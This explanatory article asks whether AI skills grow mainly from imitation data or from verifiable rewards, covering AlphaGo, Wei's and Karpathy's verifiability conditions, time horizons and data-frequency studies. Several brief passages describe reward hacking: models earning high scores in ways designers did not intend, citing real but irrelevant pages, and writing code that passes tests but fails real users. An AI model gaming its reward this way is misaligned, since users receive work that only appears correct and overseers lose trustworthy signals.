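# Predicting which AI skills grow from imitation data and which from verifiable rewards

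## How do imitation and reinforcement learning teach a language model?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are pieces roughly as long as a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A language model produces all its output this way, from translated letters to proofs of theorems.

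Developers set a language model's parameters in two main ways. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Language models have improved much faster at some skills than at others. A skill might grow quickly through imitation because people have written a lot of text that exercises it, or through reinforcement because success at it is easy to score. To predict what the next models will be good at, including harmful abilities such as persuasion and deception, we need to know which explanation is closer to the truth.

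### Predicting the next token

Imitation on a large scale works like this. A training program feeds the model the beginning of a text, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and nudges the parameters so that this token becomes a little more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, T is the number of tokens, and xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.9, that position adds −ln 0.9, about 0.11, to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The text supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it, and a single page yields hundreds of corrections.

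What does this formula favour? Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur ten times in the training text, followed seven times by "Canberra" and three times by "Sydney". The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would be closer to the truth, and its loss would be 1.39, more than twice as high. Imitation reproduces what people write, errors included, in proportion. (Context softens this. An encyclopaedia and a careless forum post look different from the first line, and a model can learn which of them tends to get the capital wrong.)

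This stage produces a base model, which continues text and may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer. So developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, a smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses. This changes the data but not the loss formula. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete open recipe, which starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, fine-tunes them on demonstrations, then trains them on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally applies reinforcement learning.

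Training on demonstrations makes a model more like the demonstrator, which does not always improve it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, fine-tuned a small base model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions. Its score on AIME, a hard American competition, rose from 7.7% to 14.8%, but its score on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems, fell from 71.6% to 65.8%. Fine-tuning the base model on 5,000 ordinary chat conversations instead lowered its MATH500 score to 46.2%.

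### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning replaces the human text with a loop of attempt, score and adjustment. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the version now common for language models. A program picks a question, the model generates several candidate solutions, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and an update to the parameters makes the solutions marked 1 more probable and the others less so. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the objective for problems with known answers:

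maximise over θ: E[ r(y, a) ]

The problem and its answer a come from a training set, y is the model's response, r is 1 if the response agrees with the answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over problems and responses. Because r is either 0 or 1, maximising the expected reward means maximising the share of attempts that succeed.

If the answer key in the earlier example lists "Canberra" as Australia's capital, the expected reward equals the probability that the model gives that answer. Imitation training settled at a probability of 0.7, but the expected reward keeps rising until the probability reaches 1. Many developers limit how far reinforcement learning changes the model. The objective in *DéjàQ* (2026), for example, subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning began.

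Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a way to score solutions but doesn't need worked ones, so a model can in principle reach answers that nobody has written down. However, it gives less feedback than imitation, which corrects the model at every token. The model may get only a single 1 or 0 after thousands of tokens, and training usually learns from that score by comparing several attempts at the same problem.

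### Where the score comes from

The cheapest source of reward is a verifier, a procedure that automatically decides whether an answer is right, such as an answer key in mathematics, a set of unit tests for a program, or a proof checker for a formal proof. Lambert and colleagues named training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a verifier returns the same score every time, instantly and almost for free. However, it only works for tasks where a program can recognise success, which rules out much of what people ask of a chatbot.

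No program can tell whether a reply was helpful. For such cases, developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. In the usual design, the reward model gives each response a number, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted preference. A difference of 1 means that about 73% of people should prefer the higher-scoring response. The reward model then scores new responses during training, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. Because a reward model only approximates human judgment, the model being trained can learn to earn high scores where the approximation fails. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the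 designers did not intend. It also happens with verifiers, though *What Broke & Why* describes learned scores as easier to exploit.

Rubric rewards fall somewhere in between. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and a model acting as judge decides which ones the response meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge returns 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the reward is the sum of these scores after each is multiplied by a positive or negative weight. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for naming likely causes and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that advises emergency care but also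 recommends the dose would earn 1 point out of a possible 8.

A rubric turns a vague task into a list of yes-or-no questions, but a judge model still has to answer them. Training with a rubric can be cheap. In a small run in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The criteria that improved most concerned style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

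### Go with human games and without them

The board game Go offers the best-known comparison of the two methods. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began as an imitator. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to maximise the probability of the move the human chose, which is next-token prediction with moves in place of tokens. It came to predict 57% of expert moves in games it had not seen. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The two training rules are nearly identical:

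imitation: change in parameters ∝ gradient of log p(human's move)

reinforcement: change in parameters ∝ gradient of log p(own move) × result

The gradient is the direction that makes a move more probable. In imitation learning, the network always steps in that direction, using someone else's moves. In reinforcement learning, it uses its own moves, stepping in that direction when it wins and in the opposite direction when it loses. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), described the aim in *AlphaGo* as "to beat the best human players, not just mimic them". Playing without lookahead, the network trained by reinforcement learning beat the one trained by imitation in more than 80% of games.

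The imitating network was still useful because the complete program also searched ahead through possible continuations. In that search, it was better at proposing moves than the stronger network derived from it. The researchers presumed this was because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves.

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. It started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). AlphaGo Zero was beating that network within 24 hours, even though the network remained better at predicting human experts' moves.

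*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, learned using only the rules and the result of each game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games.

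Most writing tasks have nothing comparable to Go's perfect verifier and endless supply of practice games, or to the lookahead search that AlphaGo Zero used at every move of its training. A more basic obstacle is that a random string of tokens will practically never form a correct proof, and a model whose every attempt scores zero has no success to learn from. Random play in Go, by contrast, still produces a winner. Language models therefore follow AlphaGo's order rather than AlphaZero's. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the standard procedure as supervised training on demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning against a verifier.

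### Pass@k and time horizon

Pass@k, a common measure in research on how skills grow, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Pass@k can distinguish between models with the same pass@1. A model that solves every problem in 10% of attempts and a model that always solves 10% of the problems but never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 10%, but their pass@10 scores are about 65% and 10%. Allowing several attempts also makes scores higher than a user who tries each problem once would find them. For example, Lambert and colleagues reported that their smallest model scored 83.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

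Time horizon expresses ability in units of human labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) ranged from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours), with writing a data-conversion script (56 minutes) in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing METR's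 latest update, reports that the newest models had a horizon of about a working week by November 2026.

A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works; agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. An agent with that horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, so the best-known measure of AI progress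 largely measures progress on verifiable tasks.

### Data coverage, verifiability or general ability

The question concerns growth, which is easy to confuse with level. A model may write a decent condolence letter because people have written millions of them, and still write them no better next year. For any skill, let g be its rate of improvement from one generation of models to the next, D its data coverage (how often the skill, or the steps it consists of, occurs in the text that models imitate), and V its verifiability (how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can check success). A rough way to put the disagreement is

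g = c + a·D + b·V

where c is an improvement that all skills share. The symbols are only a way of keeping the claims apart, since nobody has agreed units for D or V.

If the data-coverage hypothesis is right, a is the large term, and the skills with the most text to learn from would grow fastest. Skills with few examples would grow slowly even where answers are easy to check. The verifiability hypothesis makes b the large term. Skills with a good verifier would then grow faster than the rest, because models can practise them without limit and without human examples to copy, as AlphaZero did with chess.

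The general-ability hypothesis gives most of the weight to c. It holds that larger models and better training improve all skills together, and that reasoning learned on mathematics problems also helps with law or negotiation. AlphaZero did not show this kind of transfer, because it used a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. A language model, however, uses the same parameters for every task, so improvement in one skill could improve others.

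Mathematics and programming have both abundant text and verifiers that are easy to run, so their rapid progress alone can't show whether data coverage or verifiability explains it. Skills with only one of those advantages are more informative. If a skill with plenty of text but no verifier improved as fast as programming, that would count against verifiability. Rapid progress in a skill with a perfect verifier and almost no human examples would count against data coverage. If skills with neither advantage improved about as fast as programming, general ability would be the best remaining explanation.

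## What makes a skill verifiable, and what is claimed about skills that are?

The best-known statement of the verifiability hypothesis comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, who argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei also predicted that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

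### Wei's five conditions

The law starts from the observation that finding an answer and checking it can take very different amounts of work. Solving a sudoku means trying many digits in many squares, but checking a finished grid takes only a minute. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

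Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that competition mathematics is easy to check only with an answer key. Without one, checking a proposed answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Test cases serve the same purpose for programs. Verifiability therefore depends on both the task and the tools people have built to check it, and a company can increase it by paying for more of those tools.

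Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
- Fast: checking one solution takes seconds.
- Scalable: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

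When all five hold, a network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each.

A fast check can still be noisy. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives web search as an example of a task that is easy to check, because clicking a link shows whether the model invented it. But the click doesn't show whether the page supports the model's claim, and a model rewarded for working links could learn to cite real but irrelevant pages.

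Continuous reward is the loosest condition. Most benchmarks (standard tests of AI) don't meet it, since an answer is either right or wrong. Wei replies that averaging over many examples produces a graded score. That score is useful for comparing models, since one that solves 450 problems out of 1,000 is better than one that solves 400, but it doesn't help with a single hard problem on which every attempt fails.

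Wei's evidence for the law is that most proposed benchmarks have been easy to check and AI has gone on to solve them. But Wei notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tests that AI could have failed, so it can't show that checkable skills grew faster than others. Wei's own writing contains a counterexample. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei recalls that language models improved at summarising and translating faster than researchers could devise good tests, so researchers stopped measuring those skills. The data-coverage hypothesis explains this case more easily, because people have written vast numbers of summaries and translations.

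Wei's favourite example of the law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Wei notes that AlphaEvolve practises on the same problem it has to solve. This kind of search can produce an answer without making any model more skilled, and Kim distinguishes it from RLVR. Wei's law covers both, but only RLVR teaches a model a skill it carries over to the next problem.

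### Karpathy's three conditions and their revision

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He compares AI with computing in the 1980s, when the best clue to which jobs computers would take over was whether a programmer could write the work out as fixed rules, as with bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks the best clue now is whether an AI can practise the work. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt).

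Wei's conditions mostly concern how solutions are checked, while two of Karpathy's concern the attempts. Wei requires agreement on what a good solution is, but Karpathy requires only an automatic score. Karpathy gives the time people spend watching videos as an example of something AI can optimise, and that time can be recorded whether or not anyone thinks more watching is better. Karpathy's conditions therefore imply fast progress on a skill like holding someone's attention, while Wei's, taken literally, don't.

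Skills that don't meet Karpathy's conditions have to come from generalisation, which he treats as a matter of luck, or from "weaker means like imitation". He lists creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag.

Wei's law is about how easy training is. How fast a skill really grows also depends on whether anyone does the training, and Karpathy took this up in April 2026 in a talk to company founders. Afterwards, Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, published a rough formula:

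capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

A language model wrote the summary that contains this formula, and Karpathy posted it with a note that it read fine and had no glaring mistakes. In the edited transcript of the talk, he says more loosely that the pattern is some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Karpathy (2026), a post on X, adds only economics to verifiability, arguing that expected revenue decides which tasks the leading companies include in reinforcement learning. He was "still not 100% satisfied" with that account. Karpathy clearly revised his 2025 view, but he may not have chosen to express the new one as a product of factors.

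If Karpathy meant his formula as a literal product, a zero in any factor would cancel the rest, so a skill with a perfect verifier but no human examples would show no spike. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is a counterexample outside language models. A product is more plausible for language models, which need some imitation first. The formula also partly counts the same thing twice, since Karpathy says economic value matters because it attracts training attention, which is already a factor.

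One of Karpathy's examples favours data coverage as the explanation for a skill's growth, and another favours verifiability. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Karpathy attributes to a large amount of chess data that someone at the company added to the text for imitation. Chess had a perfect verifier all along, so data coverage explains the timing better. Karpathy also found that AI agents wrote code that worked but was often bloated, repetitive and awkward, and that they could not simplify a small program he had written to train a language model. Both working code and elegant code are plentiful in the text that models imitate. A test can check whether code works, but Karpathy suspects that training included no good reward for elegance. Because the data is roughly as plentiful for both, this example favours verifiability, though it is one programmer's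 experience.

### Practising a thousand times in parallel

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asked why AI had improved much more slowly at computer use (operating websites and applications as a person does) than at programming or mathematics, even though success is easy to check. For example, one can check whether an item on Etsy was ordered.

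Patel's explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that an AI can make many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. A thousand agents can practise programming by each taking an identical copy of some software and trying to add the same missing feature. They can't practise on Amazon's checkout this way, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of Slack, Gmail and other applications for practice, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once AI can build accurate copies itself.

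Karpathy's "resettable" and "efficient" conditions already cover most of this. Patel also argues that a task can be easy to check without meeting these conditions, and that this is enough to hold a skill back. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn something. If each attempt takes one minute and 1,000 can run at once, the practice takes ten minutes. If each attempt takes six months and only one can run at a time, it takes 5,000 years.

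Patel's examples of skills nearer the slow end are building a business, winning court cases and getting a candidate elected. An election has a clear result, but it comes after months of work, and nobody can rerun the campaign with one speech changed to learn whether that speech mattered. How much of an obstacle this is depends on how much a model learns from each attempt. A person may learn something useful from a single lost campaign, and a model that could do the same would need a simulator much less.

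Computer use is an ambiguous example, as Patel partly concedes. Imitation training includes much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so the data-coverage hypothesis would also predict slow progress.

### Slow, costly, subjective and undefined success

People often call a task "hard to verify" without saying why, though the remedy depends on the reason.

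For some tasks, it takes a long time to find out whether an answer was right. The investment firm Founder Collective lists diets, investments and career advice as examples. Old records can shorten the wait for some of these tasks. Trainers can have a model forecast events whose outcomes they already know, provided the model has had no access to those outcomes. This works because a forecast rarely affects the event, but it works badly for advice because records don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

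Other checks are possible today but expensive, such as having two specialists review every diagnosis. Developers could pay for these reviews or train a model to grade nearly as well as the specialists, so tasks that are expensive to check will probably become trainable before the rest.

Competent people disagree about subjective tasks, such as judging a poem. A reward model can learn what most readers prefer, but a poem that pleases most readers may not be what any particular reader means by a good one. The problem is worse when success is undefined. For example, experts may not agree on what evidence would settle whether a new philosophical theory is on the right track. More money or time doesn't help with such tasks until somebody defines success.

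A few skills are dangerous to check. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* discusses one of them, research into making very powerful AI safe. Such research may look good to human readers, but the direct way to test whether it works is to build the powerful AI.

Founder Collective also lists scarce data among the reasons, giving the example of translation into Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and north-western Canada. This mixes up the two hypotheses, because a fluent speaker could check a Tlingit translation quickly, but models lack Tlingit text to imitate.

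The table scores five tasks on all eight conditions, Wei's five first and then Karpathy's three. The scores are rough judgements, made on the assumption that the mathematics has an answer key, the diet is tested in a human trial and a real firm carries out the strategy.

| Condition | Competition mathematics | Web design | Diet hypothesis | Short story | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
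| Objective truth | Yes | Partly: clear for function, not for looks | Yes, once researchers choose a health outcome | No | Partly: owners may disagree on goals |
| Fast | Yes | Partly: seconds for function, longer for looks | No: years | Partly: seconds only with an AI judge | No: years |
| Scalable | Yes | Partly | No: each diet needs volunteers | Partly: only with AI judges | No |
| Low noise | Yes | Partly | Partly: a large trial reduces it | No | No: luck and rivals interfere |
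| Continuous reward | No: right or wrong | Yes | Yes | Partly: readers can rank stories | Yes: profit |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Partly: with new volunteers | Yes | No |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rewardable | Yes | Partly | No: people must run the trial | Partly: by an AI judge | Partly: accounts show profit, but late |

Web design rates only "partly" on noise because a site can seem to work and still be wrong. In a web application Karpathy built, a coding agent tried to match payments to customers by email address. This would work for a test customer with a single address, but a real customer who signed in with one address and paid with another might never receive what they had bought.

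Counting how many of Wei's five conditions a task meets ranks the diet and the short story in the wrong order for ease of training. The diet clearly meets two conditions, while the story doesn't clearly meet any. Yet a model can already practise stories against a rubric or an AI judge, and it can write 10,000 overnight, even though readers won't agree on the best one. It can hardly practise diets at all, because researchers can't run 10,000 trials, even if they could agree on what a successful diet looks like. Wei doesn't say how to weigh the conditions, so "proportional" has no definite meaning.

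### What would count against the law?

Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable, checkable task, but says the law makes no claim about how long this would take. If a checkable problem stays open, a defender can reply that AI hasn't solved it yet or that it has no solution, so no amount of waiting could refute the prediction. Wei also offers a bolder version, that "in the next few years" AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. This version could be refuted because it has a deadline.

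The claim about ease of training is easier to test, since it implies that the more verifiable of two tasks should be easier to train. But people can change their minds about which task is more verifiable. Gu (2026) writes that truly non-verifiable problems are rare and that most are merely hard to check, because the available measures are subjective or noisy. Karpathy thinks people can make almost anything verifiable to some extent, and suggests a council of AI judges for writing. A defender of the law could then say that writing had been verifiable after all if AI writing improved quickly, or blame the judges if it didn't.

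Judgements of verifiability may also follow progress instead of predicting it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving 12 models from a three-year period the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable at the time. Karpathy's revision also lets defenders explain away any disappointing result as a lack of attention from the companies.

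A fair test needs scores assigned before the scorer has seen the progress. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides scores that could be used for this. A language model rated 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions, including how reliably someone can verify success, how easily a computer can simulate the setting, and how often feedback arrives. Each task's score is the average of its eight ratings, rescaled to 0 to 100, except that tasks that need a human body get 0. Data entry keyers have the highest average score of any occupation, at 76.

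Comparing jobs' suitability for reinforcement learning with an older index, which measures how far language models' abilities overlap with each job, helps separate the hypotheses. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on suitability but low on the older index, because their work has checkable results and involves little text. Musicians and chief executives show the reverse. If verifiability matters most, AI should improve faster at the operators' and conductors' desk tasks than at the work of musicians and executives, once developers train on those desk tasks.

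The language model that produced the ratings may have read about AI progress and given high scores to whatever AI already does well. Two other models ranked the occupations in nearly the same order (correlations of about 0.97), but all three could share that bias. Scores on the eight dimensions also tend to rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 69% of the variation, so it's hard to use them to separate Wei's conditions from Patel's grindability.

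Even so, if scores are fixed in advance, we can say what would count against the law. Suppose a skill meets every condition, models already succeed at it some of the time, and developers spend as much computing power on it as on programming. If it still improved no faster over several generations of models than skills that fail most of the conditions, that would be strong evidence against the law. So would a group of low-scoring skills that improved as fast as high-scoring ones with similar amounts of text and effort behind them.

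Outsiders can rarely measure that effort, because the large companies publish little about what they train on. Outsiders can avoid this problem by training an open model themselves on a checkable skill that the companies have neglected. Karpathy told the founders that this works. If such training regularly failed on tasks that met all the conditions, defenders of the law could no longer blame the companies' priorities.

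## How well does the amount of training data predict what a model can do?

Wei's law still lacks a clean test, partly because people disagree about how verifiable a task is. The data-coverage hypothesis is easier to test, because researchers can count how often something occurs in a body of text and compare the count with a model's accuracy. For some abilities, the two are closely related.

### The scaling law for loss

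As language models grow and train on more text, their loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, credit the law behind it to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). It has the form

L(N, T) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/T^β

Here N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss on text outside the training set. The constants A, B, α and β come from experiments. L∞ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, because nobody can predict every next word.

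The exponents are small. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an α of about 0.083 for six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. At that rate, ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by about 17%.

Developers can use the law to estimate the loss of a model they haven't trained yet, but not to predict which skills it will have. The loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million depends on balancing chemical equations, and learning to do this cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average falls by 0.000005, which is too little to see on a graph. A model could learn thousands of skills this suddenly and its loss curve could still look smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) makes this argument and splits the loss into parts to look for the sudden changes.

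### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of what happens underneath the curve. They suppose that predicting text takes a large number of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more text than others, and a well-trained model learns the most often useful ones first. If we rank the quanta by how often they help, the theory gives the k-th one a frequency of

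p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

From this assumption Michaud and colleagues derive the power law for loss, with the same α.

They also need a rule for when a model learns a quantum, and they assume that it takes a threshold number of examples, τ. If a share p of all documents contains an example, then

documents needed = τ / p

Take a skill that appears in one document in ten million, and suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The model needs 1,000 × 10,000,000 documents, or ten billion. At 500 tokens each, that is five trillion tokens. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so they would have met the skill only about 60 times. A skill that appears in one document in ten thousand would need just ten million documents. (The 1,000 is an invented figure, and real skills probably differ in how many examples they take.)

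A developer can also change p by adding or removing documents that involve the skill. Adding them until the skill appears in one document in a million cuts the number of documents needed to one billion, which fits Karpathy's account of how GPT-4 became good at chess. Removing them, as a developer might do with documents about hacking, should limit how well a model learns the skill.

The theory also explains how a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in ability. With α at 0.083, ten times as much data lets a model learn about eight times as many quanta, but the part of the loss above L∞ falls by only 16%.

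Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law. In each subtask, a small network received a string of 100 random bits and had to output whether the number of 1s at three positions specific to that subtask was odd or even. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. They failed at each one until they had enough data, then learned it abruptly, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

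The results on real text were less clear. The Pythia models improved abruptly at one size on some tokens, but at several sizes on most, which suggests that predicting an ordinary word draws on many quanta. A broad skill such as negotiation presumably does too, so it has no single p.

### Accuracy and frequency, 2022 to 2024

The clearest evidence that models are more accurate on what appears more often in their training data comes from factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, a relevant document was one that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55%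 when there were about 10,000.

People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many such documents the first time, so having more relevant documents probably improves accuracy. They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM, to do well on rare facts.

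A model has to memorize Dante's birthplace, but it could work out 23 × 18 by following a rule. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% right on average. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the tenth of numbers that appeared most often in its training data than on the tenth that appeared least often. Round numbers are both common and easy to multiply, which may explain part of the gap, but accuracy on 23 and 24 also differed by more than 20 points. The gap between common and rare numbers nearly disappeared when GPT-J converted decades into years, where the rule is to add a zero.

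GPT-4 showed a similar pattern a year later. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave it messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 is no harder than undoing a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

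The likelihood of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The task has one right answer either way, so McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's training in predicting text.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found the same dependence in models that link images and text. They compared how well 34 models performed on 4,029 concepts, such as species of bird, with how often each concept appeared in the training images and captions. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the frequency was multiplied by a constant factor. For example, if going from 100 pictures of a bird to 1,000 adds 10 points, gaining another 10 takes 10,000 pictures in total. To check whether near-copies of the test images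 in the training data had produced this trend, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar images from a set of 200 million and trained again, and the trend remained.

These results are weak evidence about models that have since learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But it did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at the rarer task of forming them from the second letters.

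That equality arose partly because the tasks were too easy. When McCoy and colleagues made o1-preview sort words that all began with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also generated far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks. So o1-preview could often solve an unfamiliar version of a task, but doing so took more computation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1-preview also had more time to reason than GPT-4. Newer models may depend less on frequency.

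### Procedures instead of stored answers

Counting how often the answer occurs may be the wrong way to measure coverage for reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined which training documents models rely on when they reason. It used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given response would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. For two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, it ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions.

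For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematics questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere among the 5 million documents. The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do that kind of problem, with a formula or a piece of code. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line usually helped with other slope questions that had different numbers, whereas the model relied on a different set of documents for each factual question.

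This seems to conflict with what Razeghi and colleagues found about multiplication, possibly because GPT-J got most multiplications wrong, while Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that their models solved at least 80% of the time. A model that hasn't learned the procedure may recall products it has seen, so their frequency predicts which ones it gets right. Once it has learned the procedure, the frequency of particular numbers should matter less.

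The data-coverage hypothesis fits this result if coverage means the number of demonstrations of a procedure instead of copies of an answer. But that version is harder to test, because a geometry lesson, a spreadsheet formula and a physics solution may all teach a model to calculate slopes, and a search for particular words won't find them all. It is also unclear how widely a learned procedure transfers. Ruis and colleagues saw shared influence only between problems of the same type, and in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved different reasoning skills depending on the kind of algorithm.

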